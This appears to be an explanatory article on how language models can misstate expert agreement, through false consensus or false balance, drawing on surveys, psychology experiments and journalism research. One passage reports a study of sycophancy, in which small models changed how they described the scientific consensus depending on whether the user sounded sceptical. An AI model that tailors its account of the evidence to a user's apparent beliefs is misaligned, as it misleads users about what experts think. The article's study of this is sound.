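# False consensus and false balance when language models describe expert opinion

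## What are false consensus and false balance in a model's answer?

People often ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, what experts think, for example whether economists favour rent control or whether doctors recommend a supplement. The answers tend to state or imply how far the experts agree, and they can get this wrong in two ways. False consensus means claiming more agreement than the surveyed group shows. False balance means giving a view more standing than its support among experts or in the evidence warrants.

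An invented example illustrates both false consensus and false balance. Suppose a survey asks 500 transport economists whether they agree that making city buses free reduces car traffic, and 58% agree, 24% are uncertain and 18% disagree. A user then asks a chatbot what economists think about free buses and traffic.

The chatbot might reply that economists agree that free buses cut car traffic. This is false consensus, because 210 of the 500 economists surveyed did not agree. Or it might reply that economists are divided, with some expecting drivers to switch to the bus and others expecting the new passengers to be people who used to walk or cycle. Each part of that reply is defensible, but together they create false balance, because a reader would probably picture two camps of similar size when more than three times as many economists agreed as disagreed. A sound reply would be that a majority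 of the economists surveyed, 58%, agreed, while about a quarter were uncertain and 18% disagreed.

A survey like this one is an expert survey, which puts a set of questions to a defined group of specialists and records the share giving each answer. Its result is an opinion distribution, the shares of the group that agree, disagree, are uncertain or give no opinion. Chatbot answers often contain no such figures, so comparing them with a survey requires the implied distribution, which is the opinion distribution a reader would infer from an answer's wording and from the order and space it gives to different views. For example, a reader would take "economists agree" to mean that close to 100% agree, and "economists are divided" to mean a roughly even split. Readers will differ over the exact figures, so a tester has to estimate them by asking several readers or applying a fixed rule.

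Both faulty replies also leave out the economists who were uncertain, and that group can be large in real surveys. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) collects the answers that panels of leading economists gave to 885 propositions between 2011 and 2026. Of those answers, 21.0% were "uncertain" and another 17.9% were abstentions or "no opinion". An account that mentions only supporters and opponents would leave out nearly two fifths of the answers.

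### Explicit and implicit errors

An error is explicit when the answer makes a claim about experts that a survey can directly contradict. For the bus survey, "nine in ten economists agree" overstates the agreement, and "economists are evenly split" understates it. "Most economists agree" is harder to judge. It is literally true at 58%, but a reader may take "most" to mean a much larger share. At 40% it would be false, even if agreement were still the most common answer.

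Implicit errors contain no such claim. The phrase "experts say" gives no count and mentions no dissenters, so a reader has little reason to suspect that there are any. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) reports that model answers relied relatively often on a generic notion of scientific consensus, while human experts tended to cite specific evidence, such as land, ocean and atmospheric temperature records. The consensus on the main findings of climate science is real, so the phrase doesn't make an answer about them less accurate, but it would read the same if only 58% of experts agreed.

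Leaving out the dissent altogether has a similar result. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model that drafts statements on which people with different opinions can agree, and includes a warning that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting such a statement as unanimous. Every sentence in the statement might reflect what somebody in the group thinks, but it would still be misleading because it omits the minority's views.

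Implicit false balance usually comes from layout. Listing three arguments for free buses beside three against, at equal length, makes experts look evenly divided. Hedging, or weakening a claim with wording such as "may" or "some experts argue", can have the same effect. For example, "some economists argue that free buses cut traffic" makes a majority sound like an unspecified few. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of chatbots' health answers in which the scorers paid particular attention to false balance between science-based claims and claims with no scientific basis.

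The health auditors used the evidence as their standard, while the bus example uses a survey of experts. Either fits the definition of false balance. The two will often give the same result, but testers should say which one they used, because a survey records only what experts believe, and experts can be wrong.

### Truth, the model's own answer and its report of experts

An answer about free buses can involve three separate questions: whether the claim is true, what the model itself concludes, and what it says experts think. Traffic counts bear on whether the claim is true, and the model's conclusion is in its reply, but only a survey of economists can show whether the model describes their views accurately.

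Suppose 58% of economists in a survey think free buses reduce car traffic, and good traffic data later show that they do. A model that replies "Yes, they do, and economists agree on it" is right about the effect but overstates the agreement among economists. A model that replies "Probably not, although 58% of economists in a survey thought so" reports the survey accurately but is wrong about the effect. A fact-checker who looked only at the verdict would pass the first model and fail the second, while checking only the claim about economists would reverse those results.

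Published tests differ in which of these they measure. Gürdal and Torul told each of 15 models to act as an expert academic economist and vote on propositions from the economists' panels, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They then compared each vote with the experts' modal answer. This measures the model's own answer. A model that voted "agree" on the bus statement would count as a match whether it put agreement among economists at 58% or at 95%. Gürdal and Torul also caution that where, say, only 40% of experts chose the modal answer, a match shows alignment with the dominant view, which their measure cannot distinguish from being correct.

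The gap between truth and agreement is widest where experts are still arguing. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes using a language model to score opinion in the literature on high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures well above those that ordinary superconductors need. The extracted consensus differed between families of material and shifted over time. The paper also warns that citation patterns do not necessarily reflect scientific truth. The statement "physicists agree" could therefore be accurate for only some families of materials, and could be out of date within a few years. A report of expert opinion needs to give the date and the exact claim being assessed, as well as a figure for the level of agreement.

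The percentage of experts who agree with a claim is also easy to confuse with a model's confidence in it. That 58% of economists agree with a claim does not make it 58% likely to be true. A model's confidence is tested by its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its statements are right. A model could reasonably be 90% confident that free buses cut traffic, if the traffic data were strong, and still report that only 58% of economists agreed. It could also be very confident in its account of the survey and have the figures wrong.

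### The false consensus effect

Psychologists use a similar term, the "false consensus effect", for something different, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own view. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, gave 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories, each ending in a choice. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then stated their own choice. In one story, a professor lets a class vote on whether to write papers individually or in groups. Students who preferred individual papers estimated that 67.4% of their peers would choose them too, while students who preferred group papers estimated that 45.9% would choose individual papers. Averaged over the four stories, these two estimates were 65.7% and 48.5%. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis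 of 115 tests that supported the finding, with a moderate effect.

The effect is the gap between the two groups' estimates. Ross and colleagues stress that it is relative, so it can appear even when people underestimate how many others agree with them. In the term-paper story, 80% of the students preferred individual papers, but this majority estimated the share at only 67.4%. The other 20% wanted group papers and overestimated their support, thinking on average that 54.1% of their peers wanted them too.

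The false consensus effect is only a possible cause of false consensus in language models. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave the same four stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, all of which newer systems have since replaced. The models tended to stick to one option when free to choose, so the researchers assigned each model a choice and then asked it what share of people would agree with that choice. They found a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories for every model. They also distinguish the effect from hallucination, in which a model produces false content, because the effect can occur whether or not the model's reasoning is correct. However, the models were playing college students and estimating agreement among the general public, so the result is only indirect evidence about how a model describes experts.

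"False consensus" has another meaning in research on social media. *Here's Your Evidence* (Efstratiou, Efstratiou and colleagues, 2024) counted preprints that supported or opposed positions on COVID-19, such as the value of vaccines, and the tweets that shared them. It then divided each view's share of the tweets by its share of the papers. If 5% of the papers opposed a measure and 20% of the tweets shared such papers, the ratio would be 4. For views against the scientific consensus, the ratios were 2 to 10. In a model's answer, giving a minority view several times its due prominence would be called false balance. The count also leaves out papers that take no side, so it has no equivalent of the uncertain 24% in the bus survey.

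### False balance in news coverage

The idea of false balance comes from research on journalism. Reporters learn to give both sides of a dispute roughly equal attention, a sensible check on partisanship in political stories. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied how this habit had affected coverage of climate change. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories on the subject that four large American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002, and classified the 340 of these that dealt with the human contribution to global warming.

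Of those stories, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35.29% presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, which the Boykoffs judged closest to the scientific discussion. Stories that emphasised doubt made up 6.18%, and stories that gave only the case for a human contribution made up 5.88%. A 1992 *Los Angeles Times* passage they quote sets what "some scientists believe" against what "skeptics contend", without indicating how many people held each view. They wrote that such coverage made the division among scientists look "quite even", which is a judgement about the distribution of opinion that the coverage implied.

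The Boykoffs' own term for false balance was "informational bias", meaning a distortion that comes from professional routine and not from a reporter's politics. By 2008 the blog Inkstain, in *boykoff revisited*, was calling it a "false balance" problem and accepting that it was real. The Boykoffs had also classified coverage of what to do about warming, and found that 78.20% of 367 stories gave balanced attention to options ranging from voluntary to mandatory. They counted this as the same failure because, in their reading, scientists generally agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain objected that this part of the study mixed scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done.

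The objection seems right, and it applies to models as well. Whether to regulate depends on costs and values as well as on climate science, so giving several policies equal space isn't necessarily false balance. In the bus example, 58% of economists agreed that free buses reduce car traffic, but that doesn't mean they agreed that a city should pay for free buses. A model that treated agreement with the first claim as agreement with the second would be inventing a consensus on a question that wasn't in the survey.

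### What changes when a model writes the answer

Every reader of the *Los Angeles Times* on 2 December 1992 could see the same sentence about global warming, and the Boykoffs could still retrieve it a decade later. A chatbot's reply is written for one user, carries no journalist's name, and is usually read by nobody else. Newspapers also tend to name the people they quote. A 1995 *Washington Post* story identified its sceptic as Piers Corbyn of the forecasting firm Weather Action, so readers could look into his standing. When a chatbot writes "some experts argue", the user has nobody to look up. The verdict, the arguments and the account of expert opinion also arrive in a single reply, so a user who asks no further question has nothing to compare it with.

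The wording can also depend on who is asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to believe, so one would expect it to produce false balance on a settled scientific question when the user sounds doubtful. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on three small open models by changing only the attitude that the user expressed. In single replies about climate change, none of the three shifted towards false balance. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of consensus-asserting language instead nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while Mistral-7B hardly changed. On vaccines, however, Llama's rebuttals of myths became weaker under the same pressure.

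Scientific opinion was the same in both cases, but the models described it differently to the neutral user and the sceptical one. Cheon worked with models far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and counting phrases is a rough way to measure emphasis, so these figures may not carry over to larger systems. Testers of larger systems still face the same difficulty, because there is no fixed archive of the replies a model might give, as there is of the articles a newspaper has printed. A fair test has to ask the same question in many wordings and from users who appear to hold different views.

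## How do statements about experts change what readers believe?

An account of expert opinion can mislead readers even when its figures are correct. Psychologists have tested how readers respond to opposing comments from experts, to phrases such as "experts say" that give no numbers, and to short messages that state a consensus. These tests mostly used headlines, news text and brief statements, so any conclusions about chatbots are partly inference.

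### Opposing comments beside a full count

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether comments from both sides mislead readers who already have the full count of expert opinion. He recruited 402 Americans online and showed each of them one of four statements about the economy, along with the percentages of economists on a University of Chicago panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain.

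Some readers saw only the percentages. The others also read a short comment from an economist on each side, labeled by side. All readers then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 other economists would agree with the statement.

Koehler combined these three answers into one measure of perceived agreement. On the statements with near-consensus, readers who had seen the comments perceived clearly less agreement than readers who had seen only the percentages. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the divided statements, the comments made little difference. The overall effect was modest, and it was not statistically significant for the prediction about 20 further economists. The comments may therefore have changed readers' general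 impression of agreement more than their estimate of how many economists agreed.

Koehler found a similar pattern with film reviews, in three versions of an experiment with 796 recruits in total. Readers saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review. In the version that made readers rate each excerpt before estimating the score, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for well-reviewed films from 88.9 to 84.0 but hardly changed the estimate for mediocre films. The effect was smaller in the two versions that let readers skim the excerpts. Koehler suggests that comments could have more influence in ordinary reading, where they may attract more attention than a background statement about the balance of opinion.

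Another group in the film experiment read two middling excerpts for each film instead of two extreme ones. These readers perceived more agreement among the critics than did readers who saw only the counts. Two similar comments can therefore push readers towards false consensus, much as two opposing ones push them towards false balance.

Films and economics are far from the scientific disputes that prompted the worry about false balance, but researchers have also found the effect on other topics. Han, Snook and Day (2024), in *Not every story has two sides*, gave 254 people a statement about minimization, an interrogation tactic in which police play down the seriousness of an offence. Reading two opposing arguments lowered perceived expert consensus, especially when participants had learned that true consensus was high. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that climate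 change coverage giving contrarians an equal voice with climate scientists lowered perceived consensus, more so among supporters of free markets.

Koehler's experiments don't show why this happens. In the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), he suggests that readers may picture one person on each side of the dispute, and that this affects their impression of the whole profession. They may also find it hard to discount a plausible argument, even when they know that few experts accept it. Or the conflict itself may make the whole subject seem uncertain.

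### Weight-of-evidence statements

Journalism scholars have proposed weight-of-evidence reporting as a remedy. According to *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, reporters who use this approach find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience, without having to decide what is true themselves.

Imundo (2021), working with the psychologist David Rapp, tested weight-of-evidence statements in three experiments on climate change. Participants who saw contrarian views, either alone or beside the consensus view, thought experts agreed less, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Those who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and in some cases their perception of consensus and their own belief in climate change increased. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced'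 Climate Change Reporting* (2021) reports that Imundo and Rapp see such statements as a way for journalists to include fringe voices without making a consensus look like a controversy.

This seems compatible with Koehler's finding that readers underestimated the agreement even when they had an exact count. Koehler gave everyone the count, so he measured the effect of comments on readers who already had it. Imundo and Rapp tested the effect of stating the consensus after readers had seen the contrarian views. Such a statement could raise perceived agreement considerably, even if the opposing comments still kept it lower than it would be without them. The public's estimate of agreement on climate change also has a lot of room to rise. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* puts the agreement among publishing climate scientists at around 97%, and the public's estimate at 57% to 67%.

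The form of the statement matters too. The Journalist's Resource, a website for reporters, describes experiments in which news articles that gave the level of agreement as a number corrected misunderstandings about climate scientists better than articles that used words such as "most". *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, the paper that reported this finding, cites a 2013 survey in which only 22% of American adults put agreement among climate scientists above 80%, while 28% said they didn't know. The Journalist's Resource also describes a test in which 759 readers were given an invented story about pharmaceutical pollution. A version explaining the experts' positions made readers more certain about what scientists believed, which made them more certain about their own view.

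Readers can interpret the same percentage differently. Hew, Rottman and Horne (2025), in *The Language of Doubt Impacts Consensus Judgements*, showed people factual and moral claims with figures for how much of the public agreed, and asked some whether there was a consensus. Their answers depended largely on the percentage, but also on whether they already believed the claim. When the question was whether consensus was lacking, prior belief made little difference. If the same holds for figures about expert agreement, two readers with different prior beliefs could see that 58% of economists expect free buses to cut traffic and disagree about whether that is a consensus.

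### What readers take "experts believe" to mean

Headlines often omit how many experts hold a view. The BBC once published the headline "Experts think early humans ate grass", which would be true if every expert thought so, and arguably also if only a handful did.

Psychologists asked 968 people what phrases about expert opinion mean. Some people saw "experts believe", "experts say" or "experts think", and others saw the same phrases with "some" in front. Both groups then chose the closest paraphrase and gave the lowest and highest share of experts the phrase could refer to.

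| | "Experts believe" | "Some experts believe" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "some but not all experts" | 60.6% | 93.8% |
| Median lowest share | 10% | 2% |
| Median highest share | 90% | 50% |
| Gave exactly 100% as the highest share | 34% | 2.5% |

The word "some" makes such a difference because listeners expect speakers to be as informative as they can. If a host says "some guests have arrived", people infer that others have not, since the host would otherwise have said "all". "Experts believe" has no quantifier to prompt this inference. A reader may reason that the writer would have said "all experts" if they all agreed, or "some experts" if only some did. Both inferences are reasonable, so the phrase could still mean that all experts agree. An earlier study found that people took phrases such as "scientists believe" to refer to just over 50% of scientists on average, but their estimates varied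 widely.

The psychologists also tested how people choose between the two phrases. They told 2,068 people what share of experts thought a ship had hit a whale found dead on a beach, and asked them to pick a headline. The share ranged from 5% to 100%. "Experts believe" became the more popular choice at 70%, and a follow-up with more people at each level found a statistically clear preference from 80%. People therefore tend to reserve the phrase for strong agreement, but readers can't tell whether a particular writer has done so.

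Judging by the median estimates in the table, a typical reader of "some economists believe" would think at most half of economists agreed about free buses, but 58% did.

### How laypeople, scientists and models rate general claims

Phrases like "experts believe" are generics, statements about a whole category with no quantifier. Scientists often report their findings in generics too, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how such claims were rated by 192 laypeople, 240 experts with postgraduate or professional degrees, and two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They collected 50 responses from each model, and both models have since been superseded.

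Each participant or model rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and biomedicine. A conclusion could appear as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Raters used five-point scales to judge how broadly the conclusion applied to people, how credible it was, and its impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The table gives Peters and colleagues' estimates of how each group's ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople.

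| Group | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Scientists in the relevant fields were more cautious than laypeople, while both models were less cautious than laypeople. Peters and colleagues had expected laypeople to give the highest ratings. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that the caution comes from knowing the field rather than from advanced education in general.

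The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 26 of its 50 responses, compared with about 6% of the human participants who made a choice. DeepSeek, like most of the humans, preferred "this study suggests". When all groups were pooled, raters found hedged conclusions less credible than generics, and past-tense conclusions narrower but slightly more credible.

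These ratings are about findings rather than agreement among experts, so someone could think that a claim about statins applies to nearly all patients and also that cardiologists disagree about it. Peters and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may help explain why models overgeneralise when they summarise papers, but a rating is only indirect evidence of how a model writes. They also accept that a high rating may sometimes be justified, since DeepSeek often cited related findings to support its scores.

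### The gateway belief model

The gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed in 2015, describes how perceived agreement among scientists could change what people believe about climate change. In this model, a message about the scientific consensus raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate strengthens the person's belief that humans are changing the climate, which in turn increases support for policies to limit the change.

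Telling readers that experts agree changes their perception of the consensus more than their own belief in the facts. In a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, a single message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the average person who saw the message would perceive more consensus than about 71% of those who did not, and believe the facts more strongly than about 55% of them. There were too few vaccination experiments to support a conclusion about that topic.

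In a 2024 study, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested consensus messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The standard message about human-caused climate change reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but strengthened beliefs about climate change by no more than 0.10. It did not directly increase support for public action.

Supporters of the model can reply that the message affects policy views indirectly, through beliefs. This is hard to establish because experimenters randomly assign who sees the message, but not who changes their estimate of the consensus. People whose estimates rise may differ in other ways from people whose estimates stay the same, and those differences could explain their views on policy.

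Researchers also disagree about whether the messages backfire with some audiences. A reader could take 97% agreement as a sign that skilled scientists have found the truth or that they share a bias. Some researchers have suggested that consensus messages provoke reactance, a resistance to perceived pressure, among conservatives. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence that the messages backfire overall, although they accept that some reactance may occur.

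Doubt about the scientific consensus on climate change can also affect beliefs. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a reanalysis of two experiments in which Americans saw misinformation about that consensus, including a fabricated petition suggesting that thousands of scientists rejected human-caused climate change. Participants' beliefs about the climate shifted after they saw the misinformation. The reanalysis covers only misinformation that understates agreement. A chatbot that overstated agreement might move beliefs in the other direction, but experiments with messages about a real consensus can't show by how much.

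### When a chatbot is the speaker

In Wang's (2026) *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims and then rated the credibility of both the claims and ChatGPT's replies. Wang also used language models to classify features of the replies, such as their tone and cues of authority.

Differences between the users mattered most. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found the responses more credible, as did younger people, those who paid more attention to climate change and those who had used ChatGPT before. After Wang accounted for these differences, a positive tone and richer content were associated with higher perceived credibility. Cues of authority were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes to climate change.

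These are associations, and a user's question may have influenced both the tone of the reply and the rating. Acceptance of the consensus was also one of the predictors of credibility, so the result does not show that ChatGPT changed anyone's estimate of how much scientists agree. It does suggest that the people who most doubt the consensus may find an accurate account of it least credible.

The experiments on false balance, weight-of-evidence statements and "experts believe" measured how people understood expert opinion, but they used reviews, experts' comments, arguments and headlines, not chatbot replies. Peters and colleagues used chatbots, but only to rate claims. The effects may therefore not be the same size in a conversation. Koehler's readers could look back at a table showing that 93% of economists agreed. Someone who reads a chatbot's paragraphs for and against free buses often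 has no such figure, which could make the distortion worse. Unlike a newspaper reader, though, they can ask the chatbot how many economists take each view.

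## What can a survey of experts show?

We can check a chatbot's claim about what most economists think of free buses only if somebody has recorded their views. Researchers record expert opinion in several ways, and the same profession can look united in one record and divided in another. The result depends on whose answers they count, how they treat people who give no opinion and how they word the question.

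### Four records of expert opinion

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago runs standing panels of economists, formerly known as the IGM panel. It sends members a statement, and each member picks a position from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" or gives no opinion, and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. There are separate panels for the United States, Europe and finance, but 759 of the 885 propositions that Gürdal and Torul collected went to the American one. The Center chooses members for their standing rather than at random, and about half of the 179 economists in the data worked at nine universities and business schools. The panels therefore show what prominent economists think, which may differ from the views of the whole profession.

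The PhilPapers survey, run by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers in 2009 and 2020, is meant to cover a whole field. In 2020 they invited about 7,700 philosophers to answer questions from a list of 100, and 1,785 did so. On free will, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine what they do. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, which holds that people have free will and that determinism is false, and 11% thought there was no free will. Philosophers could also reply that a question was too unclear to answer, or that it had no right answer. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to guess how their colleagues had answered, and many guesses were far from the actual results, which suggests that even members of a profession can be a poor source on what their colleagues believe.

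Researchers can also count positions in published papers. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change and record whether each one endorsed human-caused warming, rejected it or took no position. This method avoids the problem of scientists who ignore surveys, but it gives more weight to people who publish a lot. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* that the literature may not contain the exact statement a researcher wants to test, and that papers published over several years cannot show what scientists think now.

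The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its authors review the literature on a finding and rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use those two ratings to assign one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can estimate the probability of an outcome, they use a separate scale on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A finding may get medium confidence because there is little evidence for it, even if few researchers dispute it. Neither scale measures the share of scientists or papers that support a finding, so a chatbot that turned "high confidence" into "90% of climate scientists agree" would be inventing the figure.

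### What the percentage is a share of

A paper by Cook and colleagues is a common source for the claim that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The paper found that 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. Of all the abstracts, 32.6% endorsed it, 66.4% took no position, and about 1% rejected it or called it uncertain.

Authors rarely use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept, so some critics' conclusion that the real consensus is only about a third is a worse reading than the one they meant to correct. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to classify their own full papers, the share with no position fell to 35.5%, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. It therefore seems reasonable to leave out abstracts that take no position, as long as anyone quoting the 97% makes clear that it is a share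 of papers that took a position, not of scientists.

Abstentions on a panel are harder to dismiss, because an economist who gives no opinion has had the chance to answer. Across all the propositions in Gürdal and Torul's data, 46% of responses were "agree" or "strongly agree". Excluding abstentions raises this to 57%, and also excluding "uncertain" answers raises it to 76%. These pooled figures don't describe any single proposition, but they show that the same answers can support both "fewer than half agreed" and "three quarters agreed".

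A list of dissenters does not show what share of experts dissent. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that opposes the theory of evolution, has gathered more than 1,000 signatures from people it describes as scientists, including engineers, surgeons and mathematicians. Vickers and colleagues estimate that at least 10 million people worldwide would count as scientists under such a broad definition, so 1,000 dissenters would be compatible with 99.99% agreement. The list does not establish that level of agreement either, because nobody asked the other scientists. A model that cited the list as evidence of a divided profession would therefore be creating false balance.

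### Who counts as an expert

In *Consensus revisited*, Myers and colleagues (2021) asked Earth scientists about the cause of global warming. About 91% of respondents said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. The figure was 98.7% among the 153 respondents whose publications confirmed them as climate experts, and 100% among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years. All three figures are correct, but they describe different groups.

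Vickers and colleagues argue against always using the narrowest group of experts, partly because a small circle of specialists can become an echo chamber, and partly because people have used the idea of a "true expert" to exclude inconvenient voices. How much the choice of group matters depends on the topic. When they surveyed scientists in five fields, 93.5% of physicists agreed that a virus causes COVID-19, compared with 93.2% of all the scientists.

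The problem is worse for the future of AI, where it isn't obvious which expertise is relevant. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) examined an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom and found that only 29 of its 170 respondents were on a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, the field that tries to build machines with broad abilities. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected the technology sooner, and with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences.

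In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to economists, AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). One question was how fast the American economy would grow each year between 2045 and 2049. Respondents answered it first based on their own expectations about AI, and then assuming that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts and the range that a typical member of each group thought plausible if AI progressed rapidly.

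| Group | Own expectations | Rapid AI progress | Plausible range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The rapid-progress column could support both "experts expect growth of 3.5%" and "experts expect growth of 5.3%". The difference matters, but Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within the groups than between them. Forecasters disagreed mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Karger and colleagues also warn that closely matching medians can give a misleading impression of agreement. A median is only the middle forecast, and the forecasts on either side of it may be far apart.

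AI specialists don't always forecast the fastest progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel when AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

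### How the question is worded

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at major AI venues. Its surveys describe very advanced AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so one might expect researchers to give similar dates for the two.

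The latest edition of AI Impacts' survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 as the year by which the researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and 2098 as the corresponding year for the automation of all occupations. The gap of 56 years is smaller than in the previous edition, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reported 2047 and 2116. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the form of the questions may explain some of it. A chatbot could quote either date as what AI researchers expect, and a user who saw only one wouldn't know about the other.

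Even a single date has to be calculated from the survey answers. In the 2023 edition, AI Impacts asked half of the researchers for the years in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The project then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The resulting year, 2047, is therefore not necessarily one that many researchers gave.

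Wording doesn't always have such a large effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four versions of a question about whether advanced AI could lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. But the choice of summary matters here too. Grace reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, so someone summarizing the survey could write either "about half of AI researchers" or "well under half".

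An open-ended question can give yet another impression. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to such a question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else. But it means that both "few AI researchers worry about extinction" and "half of AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction" can appear to have survey support.

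Sometimes the people reporting a survey accidentally change its question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of LEAP, its regular panel on AI, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, and the institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A language model that accurately summarised the uncorrected report would have repeated the mistake.

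### Non-response, small panels and old answers

Most experts who receive a survey don't complete it. Suppose the bus survey went to 5,000 economists and only 500 replied. The 58% who agreed are 290 people. If all 4,500 others disagreed, only 5.8% of the 5,000 would agree, and if they all agreed, the share would be 95.8%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the usual margin of error, about four percentage points for 500 answers, covers only the chance variation in a random sample, not any difference in opinion between people who reply and people who don't.

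Response rates as low as this are common. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it drew names from. For the 2023 edition, Korzekwa and co-authors checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to take part, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits they could compare, but a survey can't show whether the people who didn't respond hold different opinions.

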